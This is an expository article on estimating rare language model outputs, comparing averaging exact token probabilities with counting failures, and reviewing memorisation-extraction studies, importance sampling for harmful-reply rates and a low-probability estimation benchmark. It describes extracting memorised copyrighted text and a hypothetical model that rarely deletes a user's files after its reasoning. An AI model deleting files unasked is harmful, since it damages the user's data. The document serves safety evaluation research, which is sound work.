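# Averaging exact output probabilities versus counting failures when estimating rare language model outputs

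## The two estimators and the quantity they estimate

Low-probability estimation is the problem of finding out how often a machine learning model produces a particular output when that output is too rare to appear in any feasible number of trial runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem for language models as estimating the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property when its inputs are drawn from a formally specified distribution. They wanted to improve a model's worst-case behaviour, which can become much more likely when the inputs it meets in use differ from those it met before. Rare outputs also matter because models are used so heavily. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation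 in Language Models*, point out that at that volume a one-in-a-million behaviour could still occur thousands of times daily.

Work on rare language model outputs draws on methods that structural engineers use to estimate tiny failure probabilities. Engineers usually study things that either fail or hold in a given case, such as a beam under a given load, so they run many cases and count the failures. A language model that samples its output instead has a definite probability of producing each possible next token on each input, and someone with access to the model can often read that probability directly. They can therefore estimate how often a rare output occurs either by running the model on many inputs and counting occurrences, or by reading the output's probability on each input and taking the mean. Both methods estimate the same quantity. Whether the second removes most of the difficulty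 depends on some details of how models produce text.

### From scores to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next word. More precisely, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens available to it, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. To write a passage, a program picks one token, appends it to the text so far and runs the model again.

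The probabilities come out in two steps. One run of the network on an input, called a forward pass, yields a real-valued score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they do not sum to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax converts them into positive numbers that sum to one. With z_v(x) for the logit of token v on input x, and T for a positive setting called the temperature, the probability of token v is

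P_T(v | x) = exp(z_v(x) / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w(x) / T),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At T = 0.5 they are 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. At T = 0.1 the word "all" has 0.95 of the probability, and the figure for "that", which the textbook rounds to zero, is about 4 in 100 million. The network and the input are the same throughout. One setting has moved an output from fairly common to extremely rare, so a statement about the probability of a rare output means little until it comes with the decoding settings. (Decoding is the step from logits to chosen tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained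 beam search* (2026) defines a decoding scheme as exactly this map from logits to the distribution from which the next token comes.)

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature can make a token's probability arbitrarily small but never zero. As the temperature T approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring token, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Other methods can set probabilities to exactly zero. For example, top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

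Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the forward pass is deterministic when the weights, input and numerical conditions are fixed. Randomness enters afterwards, when the decoder draws a token. So the computer already has the exact probability of each token it could draw before it draws one.

### Two ways to estimate one number

An input distribution, p(x), is a specified probability distribution from which inputs x come. It might be the prompts that reach a customer-service system in a given month, or a template with a randomly chosen name and date in it. What matters is that someone can draw from it. The target is the particular token or string whose probability is wanted: for a model that writes shell commands, say, the token that begins a command to delete files. The per-input probability, π(x), is the probability that the model, under its stated decoding settings,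 outputs the target on input x. The overall probability is the average of that quantity over the input distribution:

μ = E[π(x)] = Σ_x p(x) π(x).

μ accounts for randomness in both the input and the output the model then produces. Current research often isolates one of these. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) holds a single prompt fixed and studies only the random output. It contrasts this with Wu and Hilton's problem, where the inputs are random and the model is deterministic. A deployed system that samples its replies to many users has both kinds of randomness.

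Suppose an evaluator draws n inputs x₁, …, x_n independently from p(x). The counting estimator takes one sampled output for each input and records a failure indicator Y_i, equal to 1 if the output is the target and 0 if it is not. The averaging estimator skips the sampling and uses the probabilities themselves:

counting: μ̂ = (1/n) Σ Y_i

averaging: μ̂ = (1/n) Σ π(x_i)

When outputs are sampled, both estimators are unbiased, meaning that each averages to μ over many repetitions. This is because Y_i has expected value π(x_i) for a fixed input x_i, and π(x_i) has expected value μ over the draw of inputs.

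The same two estimators appear in ordinary model testing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population, which serves as the input distribution. If the model gives its answer to a multiple-choice question in its first token, a tester can sample an answer and mark it 1 or 0, or can use the probability of the correct token as the score. Both methods have the same expected score, but the second removes the variance from sampling the answer and leaves the variance from sampling the questions. Miller recommends the second method only for tests in which the model does not write out a chain of reasoning first.

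### The engineer's version

Reliability engineers describe failure with a limit-state function, g(x), a function of the input whose sign says whether the system fails. The input x lists everything uncertain about the case: loads, material strengths, dimensions. A standard form, which *Efficient Long-Term Structural Reliability Estimation with Non-Gaussian Stochastic Models* (2025) uses, is capacity minus response. For a beam,

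g(x) = strength − load.

A beam that can carry 100 kilonewtons has g = 20 under a load of 80 and stands, but under a load of 110 it has g = −10 and fails. The failure probability is P(g(x) ≤ 0), where x is a random combination of load and strength. Some papers, including *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators* (Pham and Gorodetsky, 2021), use g < 0 instead, which gives the same probability unless g has a positive probability of equaling zero. They also write the failure probability as the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when failure occurs and 0 otherwise, which is the same form as μ.

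Engineers often restate the failure probability P_f as a reliability index, β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A failure probability of one in a million corresponds to a β of about 4.75.

Once x is fixed in the beam example, nothing random remains. The beam's probability of failing on that input is 0 or 1, so averaging it over inputs is the same calculation as counting failures. The value of g also measures the safety margin in kilonewtons (20 is safer than 1), but that margin can't be read directly as a probability.

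### Why counting fails for rare events

A failure indicator with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ). The mean of n independent indicators therefore has standard error √(μ(1 − μ)/n), and dividing by μ gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ) when μ is small.

*Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) gives the same formula for reliability problems, under the name coefficient of variation. The relative precision of counting depends only on nμ, the expected number of hits.

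If μ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 100,000 inputs, the expected number of hits is 0.1 and the relative standard error is about 316%. This understates the problem, because the estimate can only be a multiple of 10⁻⁵, so no possible result is close to μ. About 90% of runs produce no hits and an estimate of zero. Another 9% produce one hit and an estimate of 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too high.

A relative standard error of 10% takes 100 expected hits, or 100 million inputs. This agrees with the rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ with 10% error takes about 10^(r+2) samples. That many samples is impractical for an engineer when each evaluation of g is a slow simulation, but possible for small language models with a lot of compute. Wu and Hilton used 2³² samples, roughly 4.3 billion, to establish the true values they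 judged their estimation methods against. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses targets with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples would yield about four hits.

### Three populations with the same overall probability

The counting formula contains μ and n but says nothing about how π(x) is spread over the inputs. A one-in-a-million output could be slightly possible everywhere or nearly certain in one obscure corner, and counting would behave identically. For the averaging estimator the spread matters a great deal. Three invented populations of inputs, all with μ = 10⁻⁶, cover the range:

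| Population | Inputs that can produce the target | π(x) on those inputs | π(x) on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | all | 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Uneven | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| Trigger | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

In each row, the share of inputs multiplied by their π(x) is 10⁻⁶. The even population resembles a model with the same small chance of producing the target on every input. The uneven one resembles a model that has a chance of producing the target only on a certain topic. In the trigger population, the model always produces the target on one particular kind of input and never otherwise.

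The zeros and the 1 are idealised. Under plain temperature sampling, the zeros would be very small positive numbers and the 1 would be slightly less than 1. Top-k sampling can produce both values exactly because, as Hydari and Iqbal show, it gives every excluded token a probability of zero, and with k = 1 the one remaining token has a probability of 1.

### The claim and its premises

If π(x) is available exactly for any input, we can read off a rare token's probability without waiting to sample the token, even when that probability is one in a billion. This seems to remove half of the original problem, leaving only the average over inputs as the hard part for a language model. That claim rests on four premises.

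1. The model samples its output.
2. The target is a single token or a fixed string.
3. Whoever makes the estimate can read the model's probabilities.
4. Averaging π(x) over inputs is easier than the problem one began with.

None of these premises always holds. Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu after them, study models that always output the top-scoring token, so the premise about sampling fails in the best-known formulation of low-probability estimation for language models. The premise about the target holds for one token. It also holds for a fixed string, because the probability of a string is the product of its successive next-token probabilities, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. It does not obviously extend to a behaviour class, a set of many possible outputs that all count as the event, such as "any reply that contains harmful instructions". Such a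 class is probably closer to what most people worry about. Averaging probabilities also requires access to them, so a customer whose service returns only finished text can only count failures.

The premise about the average differs from the others. Sampling, a suitable target and access to the model let the evaluator compute π(x) on any input they have, but don't determine which inputs those will be. Any input would give the answer in the even population, but almost none would in the trigger population.

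## When the probability for one input can be computed exactly

The easiest target is a single token, since one forward pass gives its exact probability however rare it is. If any of several tokens would count as the event, such as a word with and without a capital letter, the evaluator can add their probabilities to get an exact total, because only one of them can come next.

Most outputs that worry people are longer than one token. Whether their probability can be computed exactly depends on how many different strings count as the event and whether the model writes anything else first.

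### Fixed strings

Suppose the target is one string of m tokens, s₁ to s_m, and the event is that the model's reply begins with it. The chain rule of probability gives

π(x) = P(s₁ | x) · P(s₂ | x, s₁) · … · P(s_m | x, s₁, …, s_{m−1}),

where each P is a next-token probability under the stated decoding settings.

In teacher-forced scoring, the evaluator appends the string to the input and runs the model once over the combined text. At every position, the model computes a distribution for the next token from the tokens up to that point, so one pass yields all m distributions. The evaluator then takes the probability that each distribution assigns to the next token in the string. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, scoring a 50-token string after a 50-token input means processing 100 tokens, compared with 99 for generating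 one 50-token reply. Scoring takes less time because a processor can work on all 100 tokens at once, while generation produces the reply one token at a time.

Suppose the model that writes shell commands can produce a destructive command three tokens long, with next-token probabilities of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.05. Then π(x) = 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵. Counting failures would take about ten million sampled replies to this one input to reach a relative standard error of 10%. Programs usually add the logarithms (−6.908 − 1.609 − 2.996 = −11.513) and exponentiate at the end, because the product of many probabilities can become too small for a computer to store. For example, fifty tokens with a probability of 0.01 each give 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

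Long strings are improbable even when the model predicts every token well. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the example of a string whose tokens each have a probability of 90%. The whole string has a probability of about 0.5% at 50 tokens and about 0.0027% at 100 tokens. They used one-pass scoring to look for memorised passages from 200 books in 14 models, sliding a window along each book ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave roughly 27,000 overlapping passages. Computing the probability of each passage took only one pass, whereas it would hardly have been practical to estimate so many small probabilities by sampling.

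The formula applies to one sequence of tokens at one position in the reply. But the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, and a dangerous command is just as dangerous if it appears later in the reply. If an evaluator wants to include other tokenizations or positions, the fixed-string case no longer applies, because many complete replies then count as the event.

### A string that greedy decoding never produces

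One-pass scoring became a standard tool in research on memorisation. The usual test had been to give a model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data, generate the next 50 with greedy decoding, and check for an exact match. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaced this yes-or-no check with the probability of the true continuation.

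One of their examples, from the open model Pythia 12B, shows how much the older test could miss. The model ranked the true token first at each of the first 36 steps of the continuation. At the next step the true token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output diverged from the passage. If it had chosen the true token, every remaining token of the passage would have ranked first. The passage has zero probability under greedy decoding but a probability of 16.2% under top-k sampling (k = 40, T = 1), so a user who kept sampling would see it about once in six tries.

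The other printed examples are similar and fairly mundane. In one, greedy decoding gives 1984 instead of 1988 as the year a Japanese handball player competed in the Olympics, while sampling produces the correct training text with a probability of 9.09%. Across 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, greedy decoding with the smaller Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3%, while sampling could reach 9.04% given enough attempts. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B reproduced more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of attempts.

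Hayes and colleagues also checked the one-pass calculation against counting. If a string has probability π on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ. For 250 Wikipedia passages, they generated 1,000 continuations each with Pythia 6.9B and calculated this chance from the observed frequencies. The results matched those from a single pass. Because the formula is a theorem, the match is mainly evidence that the software works correctly and the probabilities read from the logits are the ones the sampler uses. A thousand samples give little information about a string much rarer than one in a thousand, so the support for one-pass values in the one-in-a-million range comes from the arithmetic rather than from this check.

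### When many strings count

If the model changes one comma in a memorised passage, the formula for a fixed string treats the result as a miss. A more sensible event might be any continuation within a few tokens of the original. Writing C for the set of strings that count,

π(x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every string s in C.

Each term takes one pass, so the sum can be computed exactly in principle, but C is too large in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 50-token string, there are 50 × 31,999 ≈ 1.6 million ways to replace exactly one token. For exactly two replacements, there are 1,225 pairs of positions and 31,999² choices for each pair. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk* puts the total for up to two replacements at about 1.254 × 10¹². At a million passes a second, the sum for a single input would take about two weeks.

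The alternative is to estimate π(x) by sampling replies to the one input and counting how many fall in C. The counting problem from the previous section then applies to π(x) too. If π(x) is 0.001, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one reply in C, and about 100,000 to get a relative standard error of 10%.

Computing a lower bound on π(x) takes less computation than finding its exact value. The paper adapts beam search, a procedure that builds many continuations side by side and keeps only the most probable. At each step, its version extends 20 partial continuations by each of the 40 tokens that top-k sampling allows, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. At the last step it keeps all 800, each with its exact probability. The total probability of those in C is a lower bound on π(x), because the continuations are all different and including the ones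 left out could only increase the total. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of 0.143 under Llama 1 13B, but the lower bound on the total probability of all versions within five edits was 0.716.

The exact probability of the original string can therefore mislead if the concern is a wider class of strings. For Llama 2 70B, the same paper found 1,606 *Gatsby* passages whose exact text had a probability below 0.001 but whose near-copies had a combined probability above it. In 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero. The near-copies typically differed from the exact text by something as small as a space after a dash.

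The bound works well for memorised text because the probability is concentrated in a few strings. For a 50-token string to reach a probability of 0.001, its tokens must average about 0.87 each (as a geometric mean), and at most nine of them can differ from the model's top-ranked token. Beam search explores exactly this kind of string. The bound works much less well for a class such as "any reply that contains harmful instructions", because the probability may be spread over countless phrasings that would all be pruned. The lower bound would still be correct, but it could be zero. The method can also track an upper bound, but this is often loose.

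### Estimating a behaviour class on one input

Yang and colleagues describe what an exact calculation for an arbitrary class would involve. For any partial reply, let g be the probability that the finished reply will count as the event. Then

g(partial reply) = Σ P(next token | partial reply) · g(partial reply + next token),

summed over the vocabulary, with g equal to 1 or 0 once the reply is complete. Before the first token, g is π(x). Working backwards from the end means visiting every possible reply, and GPT-2, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible replies of just ten tokens.

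Several groups have therefore developed ways to estimate π(x) for a behaviour class while holding the input fixed. π(x) is worth estimating even when an ordinary test finds no failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

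Their estimator uses importance sampling, which draws replies from a model altered to produce the event more often, then weights each reply to correct for the alteration. At probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, it matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per request, in which we would expect an event with probability 10⁻⁴ to occur only about once, so they were quite rough at that probability.

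Yang and colleagues also use importance sampling, training an altered model for each event. They tested it on events as rare as 10⁻⁹ whose probabilities they could establish independently. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is very useful for a one-in-a-billion event, but much less precise than computing the probability exactly from a forward pass.

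Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. Their method keeps many partial replies in progress, gives more continuations to those that seem likelier to end in the event, and adjusts their weights to keep the estimate unbiased. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses a procedure from statistical physics that repeatedly rewrites part of a reply and accepts or rejects the change, so that it spends more time on unusual text. The paper applies this to a small model trained on children's stories, and suggests that estimates for a few prompts could be used to extrapolate to larger sets of prompts, as Jones and colleagues have done. When Yang and colleagues tried the rewriting procedure on their own events, it found no instances of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. They developed a rival method, so their comparison deserves some caution.

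Importance sampling also uses exact string probabilities. The evaluator samples replies from an altered model and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Computing each probability takes one scoring pass. Even with exact probabilities for every sampled reply, the evaluator can still be unsure of the total probability of the class.

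Deciding whether each reply belongs to the class is another source of error. In the study by Angell and colleagues, a second language model scores replies for harmfulness. If such a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, an event with a true probability of 10⁻⁶ will look about a hundred times more common than it is, however many samples the evaluator takes. Fixed strings avoid this problem because a computer can check for them without judgement.

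### Answers that follow sampled reasoning

Many models now write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer. Even if the target is a single answer token, its probability then depends on the reasoning that came before it. With r for a reasoning text and π(x, r) for the probability of the target once the model has written r,

π(x) = Σ P(r | x) · π(x, r), summed over all possible reasoning texts.

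One pass gives π(x, r) exactly for any given reasoning text r. But reasoning usually runs to much more than ten tokens, so the sum over all possible r has far more terms than Yang and colleagues' 10⁴⁷. In practice, the evaluator can sample some reasoning texts, compute π(x, r) after each and take the mean. This gives an unbiased estimate of π(x) and removes the randomness from sampling the final token.

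Computing the probability of the final action after sampling a reasoning text may not remove much of the sampling noise. Suppose that on some input the model deletes a user's files with probability 10⁻⁵. If every reasoning text leaves the same 10⁻⁵ chance of deletion, a single reading gives the answer. But if one reasoning text in 100,000 concludes that deletion is the right step, and the model then almost always deletes the files, nearly all readings will be close to zero and the evaluator must still sample until a rare event appears. These two cases correspond to the even and trigger populations, with reasoning texts in place of inputs. The second seems more realistic for a model whose reasoning settles its answer, which fits Miller's advice to use token probabilities only on tests without a written chain of reasoning.

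### Decoding settings

A rare target's probability is very sensitive to the decoding settings. Dividing the logits by the temperature T raises the ratio between any two token probabilities to the power 1/T. If the top token has nearly all the probability at T = 1 and the target has 10⁻⁶, the target's probability falls to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ at T = 0.7 and 10⁻¹² at T = 0.5. Hayes and colleagues point out that decoding settings act on the logits after the forward pass, so an evaluator who has stored the logits can recompute π(x) under other settings without running the model again.

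Truncation goes further and discards the less probable tokens altogether. Besides top-k sampling, a common form is top-p (or nucleus) sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and then, like top-k, rescales those probabilities.

Under top-k, a token with a probability of one in a million can survive if the model is so confident that even its second choice is very unlikely. Top-p is stricter because it imposes a minimum probability. A token survives only if the tokens ranked above it have a total probability below p, leaving more than 1 − p for that token and those ranked below it. None of these is more likely than the token itself, so its probability must exceed (1 − p) divided by the vocabulary size. With p = 0.9 and 50,000 tokens, the minimum is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Any single token rarer than that has a probability of exactly zero after truncation,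 and in practice the cut-off is usually much higher.

A longer string can still be arbitrarily rare under top-p, because its probability is the product of many moderate probabilities, but a single discarded token makes that product zero. Of the 10,000 Enron continuations that Hayes and colleagues scored with Pythia 2.8B, about 9,000 had a probability of exactly zero under top-k sampling with k = 40, slightly fewer did under top-p with p = 0.9, and none did under plain sampling. The share of passages that sampling could reach levelled off at 9.04% because no number of attempts can produce a string with zero probability.

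A zero of this kind is correct for one decoder. The same model can still produce the output if a user switches truncation off, and, as the *Gatsby* passages show, it can produce a near-copy quite often even when the exact text has zero probability.

### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can get all the logits. Commercial interfaces return much less. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a working request for the 20 most probable tokens at each step of GPT-4.1 nano's output. A rare target will seldom be on that list, but its absence still gives an upper bound. The target can't be more probable than the least probable token listed, or than the total probability left over after the 20. If the 20 add up to 0.9999, the target's probability is at most 0.0001, but it could be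 one in 20,000 or one in a billion.

Users report even less access to token probabilities from OpenAI's reasoning models. A poster in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that none has returned them since o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. In early 2026, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quoted the error message from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, those two versions return probabilities when the user turns reasoning off, unless they also request output in a fixed data format.

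These are customers' accounts rather than company policy, and newer models may behave differently. Where the accounts are accurate, an outside evaluator can't obtain even π(x, r) and has to count finished answers. The evaluator may also not know the decoding settings. The poster who quoted the error message couldn't tell whether newer models apply a user's temperature and top-p or silently ignore them.

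### Rounding

Computers store logits with limited precision. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for language models, has seven fraction bits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 16/2^7 = 0.125. Rounding alone can therefore move a logit in that range by up to 0.0625, which can change the token's probability by about 6%, since e^0.0625 ≈ 1.06.

These errors accumulate over a string. If each of 50 target tokens has a logit in this range and the rounding errors are independent, the string's probability will typically be off by about a quarter. If every error were at its maximum and in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of 23. Smaller logits have smaller rounding errors because the format spaces small numbers more finely.

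Whether rounding counts as error depends on the system being evaluated. If a deployed model samples from the rounded logits, the rounded probability is the true one for that deployment, and a more precise calculation would describe a slightly different system. But the evaluator's hardware and software may differ from the deployment's. Even on one machine, scoring a string in a single pass can add numbers in a different order than generating it token by token, and so give slightly different logits.

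A discrepancy of 6%, or even 25%, is minor when counting would probably have returned zero. It matters more when probabilities are extremely small. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) scored 50-token passages with Llama 3.1 70B and worked with probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷. Sampling could not check such figures, because even at 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing the string at least once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. The researchers judged the leading digits of these probabilities unreliable, so they rounded up to the next power of ten.

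## Greedy decoding makes the output a yes-or-no function of the input

Per-input probabilities are useful only if the decoder samples tokens at random. Under greedy decoding, π(x) is 1 if the target has the highest logit and 0 otherwise, so the overall probability μ is the share of inputs on which the target ranks first. A forward pass still produces a softmax value for the target, such as 0.003, but the decoder does not use it.

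With greedy decoding, as with the beam, averaging is the same as counting, so the averaging estimator loses its advantage. Estimating a one-in-a-million target with 10% error again takes about 100 million inputs.

### The margin between logits

For a single target token t, the engineers' definition of failure applies directly, with

g(x) = max_{v ≠ t} z_v(x) − z_t(x),

the largest other logit minus the target's logit. "Failure" here means that the model outputs the target, which happens when g(x) ≤ 0 (leaving aside exact ties). If the best competitor has a logit of 14 and the target has 11, then g = 3 and the target loses. Parulekar and Liu define the same event with the sign reversed, as a target margin of at least zero.

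The definition extends to fixed strings. Greedy decoding produces a string only if every token ranks first at its step, so g(x) is the largest margin across the steps. One teacher-forced pass gives all the margins. In the Pythia 12B example from Hayes and colleagues, a single positive margin at the 37th step was enough to prevent greedy decoding from producing the passage.

Under greedy decoding, the input fixes the entire reply, so one run settles whether the reply belongs to a behaviour class, however many strings the class contains. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the study Wu and Hilton did there, allows the event to be any computable yes-or-no property of the output, such as whether GPT-4 finds a bug in code that the model wrote. But a class like this has no obvious margin, so each run gives only a yes or a no.

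The main difference from the beam is that the inputs are discrete. An engineer can increase a load gradually and follow g to zero, but a prompt changes by whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are more than 10⁹³ possible 20-token prompts. Researchers therefore either search among token sequences or work with the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes from the input, which vary continuously.

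### What the margin adds to a count of zero

Suppose an evaluator runs 100,000 inputs and the target never ranks first. Counting failures gives an estimated failure probability of zero. If the evaluator also records g(x) for each input, they might find a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Zero is then 4.75 standard deviations below the mean, a distance that structural engineers call the reliability index β. If g is normally distributed, the failure probability is about one in a million.

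The estimate depends heavily on the shape of a tail that contains no data. If the standard deviation were 2.2 instead of 2, the probability would be about eight times higher, and a non-normal tail could change it by much more. Wu and Hilton tried a method of this kind, Gaussian Logit Difference, as a baseline. ARC describes it as barely better than predicting the same well-chosen constant for every target.

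The margin alone also doesn't determine the target's probability at temperature 1. A token whose logit is g below the top token's has e^(−g) times the top token's probability, or about one-twentieth when g = 3. With that margin, the target's probability is about 0.045 if the top token's is 0.9, but only about 0.001 if the top token's is 0.02. Greedy decoding gives the target a probability of zero in both cases.

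### Greedy decoding on real servers

Commercial systems do not always give the same output for the same input, even at temperature 0. In an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests for information about Richard Feynman produced 80 distinct completions from a large Qwen model. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

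Servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change how the logits are rounded. When Thinking Machines used software that keeps this order fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical.

For a single target token, this matters only on inputs where g(x) is very close to zero. Such inputs may still make up a noticeable share of the failures, because when failures are rare, the target tends to win by a small margin. In the normal example above, its average lead on the inputs where it wins would be only about 0.4. Rounding can turn near misses into failures and failures into near misses, so the overall rate probably changes little, but a particular failure may not recur when someone tries to reproduce it. An engineer would handle this by including the server's load in x.

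### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

In a 2025 study published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Wu and Hilton used greedy decoding throughout. They estimated how often a given token ranks first in three small transformers with one, two and four layers.

Each of the eight input distributions draws the token at every position independently. One gives strings of hexadecimal characters, another gives Python tokens ending in a colon, and a third gives "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Even the distribution of English words produces gibberish, because it ignores the other words when drawing each one. Independent draws make the exact probability of any input easy to compute, which the importance sampling methods need, but the inputs have little in common with real prompts.

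For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. (The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 suitable targets for the two-layer model and 135 for the four-layer model.) Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per target. When counting uses that many inputs, a target with probability 10⁻⁵ has a roughly even chance of appearing at least once, and a target with probability 10⁻⁷ has about a one in 150 chance.

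The paper compares two kinds of method. ITGIS and MHIS apply importance sampling to the inputs rather than to the replies. The other methods, called activation extrapolation, fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits and estimate how much of it lies in the region where the target token has the highest logit. Gaussian Logit Difference is the simplest of these.

A more elaborate method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the activations just before the model computes its logits and splits each input's activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part and finds the fraction of combinations in which the target has the highest logit. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

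Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC was still more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target. This could matter for a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible but estimating the hash's probability is easy if one treats the outputs as random.

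### How reliable are the true values?

Wu and Hilton's reference probabilities also come from counting. A 10⁻⁹ target is expected to appear about 4.29 times in 2³² samples, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 1/√4.29 ≈ 48%. The error falls to about 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷.

This affects a sizeable part of the benchmark. According to Parulekar and Liu, 480 of the 2,048 targets for the one-layer model had fewer than 20 hits. The selection rule also adds a small bias. A target needed at least five hits to reach a measured probability of 10⁻⁹, so some targets near the boundary qualified through luck, and their reference values are probably too high. An error this size hardly matters when an estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, but it can affect comparisons between methods that perform similarly.

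### A different loss reverses the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss. With r for the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, while one ten times too high costs 1.4. (ARC's summary has the ratio upside down, which would make overestimates the costlier error.)

An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and the importance sampling methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, replacing an estimate x with ax^c + b and choosing the constants to reduce the loss. Parulekar and Liu object that this requires knowing the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not know in practice.

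Their replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, needs no such adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

B(q | p) = ∫_q^p (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p = 0, and α controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes both about equally. At α = 2 it is almost the Itakura–Saito loss and penalizes underestimates more. When averaging over targets, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α−2) so that the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare targets.

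They also introduce an estimator, GA-AMLS, that uses the margin directly. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations, keeps the 40% closest to producing the target, and copies these until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each set randomly, rejecting any move that falls short of the current margin threshold. It repeats this until the threshold reaches zero, and the estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. Since 0.4²³ is about 10⁻⁹, a one-in-a-billion event takes around 23 rounds, each involving only an event with a 40% probability.

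The table gives the average losses for all four methods, where lower is better.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

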